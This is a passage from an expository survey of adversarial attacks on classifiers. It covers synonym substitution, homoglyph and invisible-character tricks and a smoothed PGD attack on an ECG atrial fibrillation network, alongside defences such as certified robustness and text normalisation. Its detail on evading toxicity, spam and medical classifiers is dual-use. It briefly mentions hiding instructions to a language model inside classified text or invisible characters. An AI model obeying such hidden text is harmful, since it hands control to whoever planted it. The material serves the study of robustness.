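Similarity in steps 2 and 4 means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jin and colleagues report a minimum similarity of 0.7 for a pair of words, while Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler uses 0.5.

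In one example, TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" in a negative sentence about a film's characters. These changes caused an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, to classify the sentence as positive.

In the original experiments, Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack 1,000 texts from each collection. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB with an average of 6.1% of the words changed, from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp with 13.9% changed, and from 86.0% to 11.5% on Rotten Tomatoes with 16.7% changed. A simpler convolutional network, which processes short runs of words, fell from 89.2% to zero on IMDB with 3.5% of the words changed.

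The attack also needed few queries, about 166 for a Rotten Tomatoes sentence and 1,134 for an IMDB review. Most of its effect came from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell only to 68.3%. The altered texts transferred poorly between models, and the two older networks still correctly classified about 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT.

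In a small check by Jin and colleagues, two human judges labelled 100 Rotten Tomatoes sentences and their altered versions, and the labels agreed in 92% of cases. The judges rated the similarity of the sentences at 0.91 out of 1 on average. The paper also lists some obvious failures. In a sentence about a man who "shows" ransom money to another, TextFooler replaced the verb with "testify", which is a synonym of "show" only in a different sense.

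### Replacements from a masked language model

A fixed list of synonyms gives the same replacements for a word regardless of the rest of the sentence. Several later attacks, including BERTAttack, BAE and CLARE, therefore take replacements from a masked language model, a network such as BERT that has learned to predict a hidden word from the words around it. The attacker hides a word, uses the model to predict words that could fill the gap, and tests them on the classifier.

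Such a model is unlikely to suggest "testify" for the ransom money, because the result isn't a normal English sentence. However, a word can fit a gap and still have the wrong meaning. In "the acting was ___", both "superb" and "dreadful" fit well, and a sentiment classifier ought to change its answer when one replaces the other. TextFooler's word vectors are designed to keep antonyms apart, but an attack based on a masked model needs a further check to rule them out.

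### What happened under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and collected ten answers for each example. They thought earlier studies were wrong to ask whether the sentences were "similar", because sentences that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. TextFooler's examples scored 3.28 on average, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70. Both were below 4 ("agree"), which Morris and colleagues considered the lowest acceptable average. An automatic grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

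To find limits that matched people's judgement, they then surveyed people on whether swapping one word for another would change a sentence's meaning, and set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. In a second survey, they compared five minimums for the similarity of whole sentences and chose 0.98, using a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect. The search procedure stayed the same.

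The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded against BERT, as a percentage of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. Each of the last three columns gives the results with a different one of the three new limits removed and the other two kept.

| Collection | TextFooler | All stricter limits | No word limit | No sentence limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
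| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

The limit on word similarity had by far the largest effect, and the grammar check had hardly any. With all three limits, the average score for preserved meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes.

A better search would have recovered little of the lost success. Morris and colleagues tried GeneticAttack's search method, which keeps a population of altered sentences and repeatedly combines the best ones. Under the strict limits, it succeeded on 12.0% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences, against 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but used about 160 times as many queries. It also did slightly better under the loose limits. TextFooler's original advantage over GeneticAttack therefore came from laxer limits on meaning, not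 from a better search.

These results don't show that BERT is robust to every rewording that keeps the meaning, because a fixed similarity limit rejects some good replacements along with the bad ones, and the attack could replace only single words. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would perform on careful paraphrases.

People found successful replacements more often than the strict program did. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who had to preserve both the sentiment and the naturalness of a text fooled the classifier in 49% of their attempts. But the edits that fooled the classifier were also more likely to change the sentiment. When other people rated the human-made examples, 58% of the successful ones had kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones.

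The two groups also disagree about whether TextFooler's examples help in training. Jin and colleagues added them to BERT's training data and reported that its accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs and found no significant change. Robustness varied so much between runs that the earlier gain may have been due to chance.

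### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran the largest test on people, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They used nine word substitution attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on all three collections. From the 25,283 successful attacks, they drew about 3,000 texts for the survey. Of the 378 adult participants, 200 came from the paid research platform Prolific and the others from university networks and social media. In English, 136 participants were native or bilingual speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

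Each participant first read five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time in random order. They labelled each text as positive or negative, rated its clarity and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals.

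Participants gave the correct label 88.78% of the time for original texts and 71.86% of the time for altered texts, so the excess error due to the attacks is about 17 percentage points. People often say that 28% of the attacks changed the label, but that figure includes ordinary human error, since participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the original texts.

Given the 17-point drop, the share of altered texts that were invalid is probably between about 22% and 44%. The lower figure assumes that the invalid texts had all clearly switched to the opposite sentiment. The higher figure assumes that they had become so muddled that readers were guessing, since a guess still matches the original label half the time. Both figures are higher than for CIFAR-10 images, where about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their labels.

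The average hides large differences between the attacks:

| Attack | Method | Original label kept | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
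| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Original texts | None | 88.78% | 21.43% |

For BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks use masked language models, and both scored lowest for preserving meaning, at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 4. Yet readers found fewer new grammar errors in texts from these two attacks than from any other, as one would expect from methods that choose words for how well they fit the sentence. BERTAttack also uses a masked language model, but readers reported new grammar errors in 55.4% of its texts, the highest share for any attack.

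How often readers gave the expected label did not differ significantly between the originals and the last four attacks in the table. At least two of these attacks, TextFooler and FGA, take their candidates from word vectors that keep antonyms apart. The order of the four means little, because each figure is based on only about 90 to 205 answers and has a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points.

Sounding unnatural was a much more common problem. Readers suspected that a computer had changed 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Half of the texts shown were altered, so readers were right about 69.5% of the time. Morris and colleagues gave a different group a similar task using only TextFooler's examples and found almost the same accuracy, 69.2%. Those readers suspected 57% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals. Under the stricter limits, accuracy fell to 58.8%,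 much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants in the larger survey found 45.28% of the changed words in texts they already suspected, and 52.38% when they knew how many words to look for. Readers thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the attacked texts with the lowest clarity rating, but only 25.5% of those with the highest.

Two of the survey's findings about grammar may be reversed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors, and that people saw fewer errors as more words changed. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, people were actually more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors, and saw more errors as more words changed, as one would expect. The finding that readers saw newly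 introduced errors in 40.6% of texts came from a separate question and wouldn't be affected.

The survey also covered only sentiment in English texts of up to 50 words, so its results may not hold for long reviews or formal writing. Participants knew that some of the texts were altered and were looking for signs of it, unlike ordinary readers of film reviews. The sample deliberately covered a wide range of perturbation sizes, up to 40% of a text's words, whereas TextFooler changed only 17% on average in its original test on Rotten Tomatoes. Suspicion rose with the number of changes, so the survey probably overstates how suspicious a typical attacked text looks, and FGA's low suspicion rate may partly reflect its cap of 20%. Validity showed no such relationship, so this problem affects the figures on labels less.

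### Does TextFooler produce real adversarial examples?

The two studies' findings on TextFooler seem to conflict. Morris and colleagues report that most of its successful attacks disappear once replacements have to preserve the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave its altered texts the original label 85.9% of the time, only about three percentage points below the rate for unaltered texts.

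Both can be right, because keeping the sentiment is much easier than keeping the meaning. If "a riveting thriller" becomes "a charming comedy", the meaning changes but the review is still positive, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong. Many of TextFooler's successes are therefore adversarial examples under the definition used here, which requires only that the correct label stay the same.

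Whether awkward or meaning-changing substitutions matter depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a rude review past an automatic filter may not care about an odd word or two. Someone spreading a particular false story has to preserve the story, and someone writing a phishing email has to avoid making the reader suspicious. The original success rates of 85% to 93% are a fair guide to the first case at most. The strict rates of 5% to 14% are closer to what single-word replacement can achieve in the other two.

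### Proving that no substitution works

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, but when the sets of allowed replacements are small enough, it is possible to prove that no attack can succeed. Jia and colleagues produced the first such proofs for whole reviews. They allowed each word up to eight replacements, its nearest neighbours in the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, and used a language model to remove any that made the text too improbable. Even with these limits, a typical IMDB review had $10^{31}$ possible versions, and one had $10^{271}$, because the attacker could replace every word at once.

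The simpler approach of treating all neighbouring words as the same word fails because two neighbours of a word may not be similar to each other. When Jia and colleagues linked neighbours to neighbours of neighbours, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They used interval bound propagation instead. For each word, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each component across the vectors of all allowed replacements. These ranges form a box that contains every possible replacement. The method then computes, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce from anything in the box.

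For a score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ in which each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest possible value is

$$s_{\min} = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i + b .$$

For example, suppose a classifier labels a review positive when the score $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive. If $x_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and $x_2$ between −0.2 and 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Every combination of replacements therefore leaves the review positive, so none needs to be tested. If $x_2$ could go up to 0.3, the lowest possible score would be −0.1, and there would be no proof. An attack still might not exist, because these ranges also include many points that match no actual word.

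An ordinary network gives ranges too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to minimise a mix of the usual loss and the highest loss possible within the box. They started with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. The network also learned a transformation of the word vectors that fitted neighbouring words into tighter boxes. Without this transformation, they could prove robustness for at most 52.2% of the development reviews.

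Their best IMDB model was a convolutional network. They proved that it classified every allowed version correctly for 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews, and a genetic search found no error on 75.0%. The true robust accuracy for these replacements therefore lies between the two figures, a far tighter range than attacks alone can give. The same network with ordinary training scored 7.9% under attack, and training on random substitutions raised this only to 35.2%. The proofs for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

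The method lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. It also works badly for deep networks because the ranges widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT the ranges become too wide to be useful.

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it never looks inside the network. It replaces the original classifier $f$ with a vote. As *CluCERT* (2025) describes it, a random process $T$ replaces some of the words in a text $w$ with similar ones, and the smoothed classifier gives the most common answer:

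$$g(w) = \arg\max_c \; P\big[f(T(w)) = c\big] .$$

If an attacker swaps one word for a close synonym, the random process still produces mostly the same texts, so the votes can shift only by a limited amount. When the leading label is ahead by more than that amount, the swap can't change the result. Researchers estimate the votes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated high probability.

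The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy when the attacker may use any word. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measured this loss on a classifier that takes both text and images. Replacing 10% of the text with random words lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 32.4%. When the random words affected only an ending added to the text, accuracy at the 25% replacement rate was still 94.9%. The loss of accuracy explains why most guarantees cover only a short list of synonyms for each word.

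### The newest figures

The 2022 paper on causal intervention reports certified robustness on 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Two later papers report "certified robust accuracy" of up to 84.3% and 90.7%, but this is a different measure.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train a network to have small slopes. If $M_{ij}$ is the steepest that output $i$ can ever be with respect to input $j$, then a change $\delta$ in the word vectors can alter that output by at most

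$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

This bound is valid and could be used to certify individual texts. But the 84.3% reported for IMDB is the accuracy under one attack, PSO, not the share of reviews for which the bound proves that no substitution works.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits the network's curvature, meaning how quickly its slopes change. Its bound adds a curvature term to the sum above. That sum was already a sufficient bound and the curvature term can't be negative, so the new bound is never tighter than the old one. Any improvement must come from how the extra penalty affects training.

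The 90.7% is again accuracy under PSO, but on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topic classes. It also covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so its robust accuracy on all texts is about 57%.

This matters for the claimed improvement of 23.4 points over the 2025 method, which scored 67.3%. The older paper describes its test texts as a random sample and doesn't mention excluding texts the network already misclassified. If 67.3% is a share of all the texts, the newer method did about 10 points worse on this test, not 23 points better. The same correction would remove the newer method's advantage on IMDB.

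Bouri and Saoud also report that their method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 10.3% to 90.6%, but they tested it with a fixed attack on only 500 reviews. As with image defences, the next step is to try an attack designed for this method. Until someone does that, or counts how many texts the bound certifies, the 76.45% from 2022 is a better reference point for what researchers have proved on IMDB.

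Even a sound proof covers only the replacements it assumes. Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified defences rely on knowing the attacker's list of synonyms, which is unrealistic because attackers can use any words they like. A proof that covers eight replacements for each word doesn't cover a ninth, an added or deleted word, or a misspelling.

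## Misspellings, invisible characters and language-model classifiers

An attacker can also leave every word in place and change single characters. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) sorts text attacks by what they are meant to preserve, which is meaning for synonym attacks and appearance for many character attacks.

Typos are the simplest character change. The attacker swaps, deletes, inserts or replaces a letter or two in the words that most affect the classifier's output. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), a 2018 attack of this kind called DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of classifiers older than BERT from 99% to 40% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails, and from 87% to 26% on IMDB. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* left typos out of its 378-person survey because they are easy to see and spelling checkers can undo many of them.

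Look-alike letters are harder to spot than misspellings. Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard assigns a number to each character, and a font supplies the shape on the screen. *Data interference* (2025) defines homoglyphs as characters with different numbers but the same or nearly the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".

An attacker can change the stored text without changing how it is displayed. Unicode includes characters with no visible shape and control characters that reorder the text around them or hide part of it. Criminals used such characters before researchers studied them as attacks on classifiers. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method from 2018 in which attackers put invisible characters inside web addresses to get past Microsoft's email security.

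These changes work because a text classifier processes the stored characters, not the letter shapes a reader sees. A program called a tokeniser first splits the characters into words and fragments from the network's vocabulary. One foreign letter or invisible character inside a common word can make the tokeniser split the word into rare fragments or replace it with a marker for unknown text.

### When imperceptibility is exact

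Write $r(x)$ for the picture that a screen shows for the stored text $x$. An encoding change can produce an altered text $x'$ for which

$$x' \neq x \quad\text{and}\quad r(x') = r(x).$$

Someone who sees only the screen can only guess which version was altered. This is not true of synonyms or typos, which always visibly change the text.

The same equation leads to a complete defence. If a classifier $g$ takes the image as input, then $g(r(x')) = g(r(x))$, so the attack can't change its answer. A service can therefore turn incoming text into an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR) and classify the result. It can also normalise the text, converting it to a standard form before classification. This removes the perturbation whenever the original and altered text have the same standard form.

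Whether two texts look identical depends on the software that displays them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Only 130 stayed invisible in all three, and some of those may still show up in certain browsers or editors. How similar homoglyphs look also depends on the font, so substituting them is usually only approximately imperceptible.

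Unicode defines four normalisation forms, which merge different ways of storing the same character, such as an accented letter stored whole or as a letter plus an accent. They don't merge the Latin and Cyrillic "a", which are different letters that look alike, so catching those takes a separate table of look-alikes. Deleting invisible characters is usually harmless in English, but some scripts and emoji need them.

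### The *Bad Characters* experiments

The best-known study of these attacks is *Bad Characters*, by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021). They attacked eight models, three of them commercial services from Google and Microsoft, on five language tasks. All the attacks were black-box, with unlimited queries.

The budget ranged from zero to five changes per text, where each change was a single invisible character, homoglyph, reordering or hidden character. A genetic search determined where the changes went.

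On 250 toxic comments, up to five changes reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by as much as 75%. All the comments were toxic, so the test measured how often the classifier missed abuse but not how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments. The performance of Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, also fell in a test on 50 sentences.

Targeted attacks also worked. One model had to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The attacker tried to obtain each of the three labels in turn, so about 33% of attempts would succeed without any change. With five changes, up to 80.0% succeeded, compared with 79.6% when the attacker saw only the model's final label. For a DistilBERT model that sorted texts into six emotions, the highest success rate was 79.2%, compared with about 17% expected without any change.

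Invisible characters alone had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the emotion model or a model that finds names in text. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenisers ignored these characters or that the training data already contained them. The successful attacks on those models used homoglyphs, reorderings or hidden characters. Hidden characters are awkward to use because most programs don't copy hidden text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the stored text directly.

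The OCR defence performed as the equation predicts in a test on a translation model. It blocked every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or hidden characters. It also blocked most homoglyph attacks, but some succeeded because a homoglyph can look slightly different from the original character and the OCR program sometimes misread it. OCR errors also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%.

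*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) later used these attacks against a BERT fact-checker and found that they often changed names and main verbs, the words a claim depends on. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues showed in *Boosting Big Brother* that unusual encodings could also manipulate Google and Bing results.

Some classifiers remain vulnerable to homoglyphs. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The detector caught every text before any characters were replaced. Replacing 5% of the characters with homoglyphs, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection. At 20%, or about 60 characters, 41% escaped, and replacing more made no difference. At every replacement rate, the detector's average score was close to the share of texts it caught, which suggests that it usually gave scores near 0 or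 1, even when it was wrong.

### Do attackers need to hide the change?

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom an attacker might have. At the strictest level, the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original. At the next, changes can be visible as long as they preserve the original's content. Other attackers can submit any input that looks unsuspicious, or any input with a certain kind of content, and the least constrained can submit anything.

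"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible. A less noticeable change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery or making the attack easier to deny, but an attacker who can't find an invisible change will normally use a visible one.

An email spammer needs the recipient to understand the advertisement, but the recipient never sees an original to compare it with. The spammer can even write a completely new message. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which a spam filter's accuracy dropped from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. Such messages aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, because nobody altered an existing input. A test that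 only alters old spam therefore covers only part of what a spammer can do.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make the same case for text in general. They think an attack should aim first to fool the detector, keep the harmful message and use few queries, with small changes and good grammar secondary. They also criticise researchers for testing attacks on sentiment classification, which has little to do with security, and for assuming that attackers can see confidence scores.

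One example is a rude sentence about a toaster. A word substitution attack changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which left the sentence close to nonsense. Someone imitating a real internet user instead put a space inside the swear word and added "peace" a few times at the end. Any reader would notice these changes but still understand the sentence.

Chen and colleagues built an automatic attack called ROCKET from simple tricks of this kind. It uses only the classifier's final decision and requires no knowledge of language technology. The table compares its success rates with those of three earlier attacks on five security tasks. DeepWordBug's figures are for the stronger of two settings.

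| Task and dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERTAttack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Unverified reviews (Amazon-LB) | 92.1% | 9.0% | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets (HSOL) | 95.7% | 10.4% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 99.3% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Sensitive emails (EDENCE) | 96.3% | 23.9% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% |

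BERTAttack was more successful than ROCKET on three of the five datasets. ROCKET's main advantage is that it needed between 7 and 72 times fewer queries, which matters to an attacker whose account a website might block after a few dozen rejected posts.

Every attack nearly always failed on spam, the standard example of a task where the attacker doesn't care whether changes are visible. Length may be part of the reason, since a few damaged words probably matter less in a long email. DeepWordBug's query count, which rises with the number of words in a text, was about 264 per spam email but only 22 per tweet. TextFooler's success rates are also far below the 85% to 93% it achieved against BERT on film and business reviews, which supports the complaint that results on sentiment classification are a poor guide to security tasks.

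### When validity and naturalness matter

Adversarial text must still be valid even when its changes don't have to be imperceptible. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a hate speech attack fails if nobody recognises the text as hateful, however the classifier labels it. Chen and colleagues agree, and consider preserving the message as important as fooling the detector. They differ mainly on naturalness, which Dyrmishi's group considers essential for any system whose output people read.

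Checking that an altered text keeps its correct label is sometimes too weak a test of an attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an attack on a fake-news detector that put the name "Donald Hobo" into a story. The story was still false, so its correct label hadn't changed, but a false story about a nonexistent person is useless to someone who wants to damage a real politician. A spammer who only needs to get some advertisement through has much more freedom than one who has to deliver a particular message.

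Naturalness matters when the attacker has to win the reader's trust, and Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. It matters much less for an insult, because the victim will understand it however strangely it is spelled. Some readers, such as the viewers of an illegal boxing stream, may even want the attacker to succeed. However, a human moderator may remove a visibly disguised insult after it gets past the classifier.

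Boucher and colleagues suggest a case that comes closer to requiring invisible changes. A dishonest company could alter its financial filings so that analysts' search engines miss bad news, and visible tampering might expose the fraud. But even here, readers have no clean copy to compare the filing with, so it only has to look normal.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text when asked to label it. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacked two such models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on tasks that included spam detection. One language model wrote altered versions of a text, and another checked that they stayed similar to the original. The attack often succeeded even without repeated revision. An older method, which hides instructions to the model inside the text, had little effect on GPT-4o but some effect on Llama. Both targets are 2024 models, and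 newer ones may do better, but the results are evidence that size alone doesn't stop attacks that reword the text.

Most of the evidence on misspellings comes from tasks other than classification. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which typos as small as "libarary" for "library" made both small and large models perform worse, though the larger models' performance fell somewhat less.

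Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent measurements in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they inserted at least one invisible character after every visible one. A 200-character question therefore received at least 200 insertions, while most of the *Bad Characters* experiments made at most five changes. The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.

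With one insertion per character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and with three it was still 70.6%. Qwen3-30B did much worse. Even when it reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one insertion, 7.0% with two and 2.2% with three. Llama models had almost no robustness to the insertions. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones.

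Zhuo and colleagues then separated two possible causes, the broken-up words and the extra characters, by giving models the clean problems one letter at a time. This broke up the words without adding noise. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0% and Llama3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%, but the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%. Large models can evidently read text letter by letter, so most of their difficulty comes from the noise.

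Models that first wrote out a clean copy of the problem were more likely to solve it. When Qwen3-30B answered problems with one insertion without step-by-step reasoning, telling it to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding a worked example raised it to 78.8%. A BERT classifier cannot repair its input this way before answering. Longer problems were harder, and adding a long, irrelevant introduction lowered the reasoning version's accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%.

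The best of these models therefore seem to handle character noise better than BERT-era classifiers, but the comparison is rough. Boucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging places to put a few changes, whereas Zhuo's group put noise everywhere without such a search. The tasks also differ, because solving a maths problem requires nearly every number to be intact, while a toxicity label can depend on one word that an attacker could target. A fair test would use the same texts and attack budget for both kinds of model and let the attacker search against each.

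*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognise many homoglyphs (look-alike characters) and replace them with the normal characters, but could not identify some that people could read easily.

A model that reads invisible characters well has a different weakness, because an attacker might use text that people can't see to give it instructions. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading models and found that some could decode such text. Removing unneeded invisible characters before the text reaches the model guards against both problems.

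## A smoothed attack on an atrial fibrillation classifier

Atrial fibrillation (AF) affects 1–2% of people, according to PhysioNet (2017), a public archive of physiological recordings. It raises the risk of stroke and heart failure. AF often comes and goes, so a short recording in a clinic can miss it. Smartwatches and other small monitors can record the heart far more often, but they produce more ECGs than doctors could read, so neural networks are an obvious way to sort them. Han and colleagues attacked one such network in 2019. Their main difficulty was making the altered traces still look like ECGs.

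### The recordings and the network

The data come from PhysioNet's 2017 competition. Patients recorded themselves with a single-lead device made by AliveCor, which took 300 samples a second and filtered out very slow and very fast changes in the signal. The public set contains 8,528 recordings lasting from 9 to about 60 seconds, half of them no longer than 30 seconds. PhysioNet kept another 3,658 recordings private for scoring.

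Each recording belongs to one of four classes. In the version that Han and colleagues used, 5,076 recordings show a normal rhythm, 758 show AF, 2,415 show some other rhythm and 279 are too noisy to classify.

These labels are not entirely reliable. A single expert assigned the original labels, which put only 46 recordings in the noisy class. PhysioNet later revised them. Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2018), who organised the competition, report in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* that experts disagreed strongly about a significant fraction of the labels.

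Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network from *Towards Understanding ECG Rhythm Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Attention Mappings*, by Sebastian Goodfellow, Goodwin and colleagues (2018). (Ian Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, is a different person.) PhysioNet lists four joint winning teams for the competition, none of which includes the network's designers, although Han and colleagues say the network won.

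The network was trained on 90% of the public recordings and tested on the remaining 10%, about 850. Its accuracy was 0.88. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.87 across the three classes other than noise. A program that always answered "normal" would have an accuracy of about 0.6.

The attack was white-box. For normal, other and noisy recordings, any wrong label counted as a success. For AF recordings, only the label "normal" counted, because a patient whose AF goes unnoticed may suffer a stroke that treatment could have prevented.

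### Why plain PGD draws square waves

Han and colleagues started with ordinary PGD, using a budget of 10, a step size of 1 and 20 steps. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves every sample up or down by 1.

If the gradient stays positive at one sample and negative at the next, their perturbations reach the limits of +10 and −10 after ten steps and stay there, leaving a jump of 20 between them. The full perturbation tends to consist of flat stretches at the upper or lower limit, separated by sudden jumps.

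This kind of pattern looks like faint grain in a photograph, but on an ECG the jumps show up as square corners, because much of the line between heartbeats is smooth and nearly flat. The AliveCor filter makes the jumps stand out more, because it has already removed the fastest changes from the genuine signal. Han and colleagues concluded that a doctor would probably recognise such a trace as artificial.

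### Smoothing inside the attack

The remedy is to replace each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, an operation called convolution. The list of weights is called the kernel. A very small kernel might give half the weight to the value itself and a quarter to each neighbour. The table shows the result of applying this kernel to three short perturbations, assuming each pattern continues beyond the ends.

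| Pattern | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid alternation | 10, −10, 10, −10, 10, −10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Single spike | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 2.5, 5, 2.5, 0 |
| Square step | 10, 10, 10, −10, −10, −10 | 10, 10, 5, −5, −10, −10 |

Smoothing removes the alternation, flattens the spike and turns the square step into a slope. It barely alters a slow change that keeps the same sign over many samples.

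Han and colleagues used five larger kernels, 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples long. At 300 samples a second, these cover between 17 and 63 milliseconds. Their weights follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, so that a neighbour $d$ samples away receives a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the width $\sigma$ is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 samples for the five kernels in turn. The attack averages the results of all five:

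$$x'(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K_i .$$

Here $x$ is the original ECG, $K_i$ is the $i$-th kernel, $*$ means convolution and $\theta$ is a raw perturbation, which can be arbitrarily jagged. With these kernels, a rapid alternation between +10 and −10 shrinks to about 0.4. A square step from +10 to −10 spreads over about 60 milliseconds, and its largest jump between neighbouring samples falls from 20 to about 3.3.

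An attacker could simply run PGD and smooth the finished perturbation. But if the network had reacted mainly to the rapid alternations, little of the attack would be left. Han and colleagues instead ran PGD on $\theta$ and smoothed it before every evaluation of the network:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\theta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta L(x'(\theta^{t}), y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ clips every value of $\theta$ to between −10 and 10. They used the perturbation from ordinary PGD as the starting point and then took 40 steps of size 1.

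The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is what makes this work. If $k_d$ is the combined weight that the five kernels give to a neighbour $d$ samples away, then, away from the ends of the recording,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_{d=-9}^{9} k_d\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{j+d}} .$$

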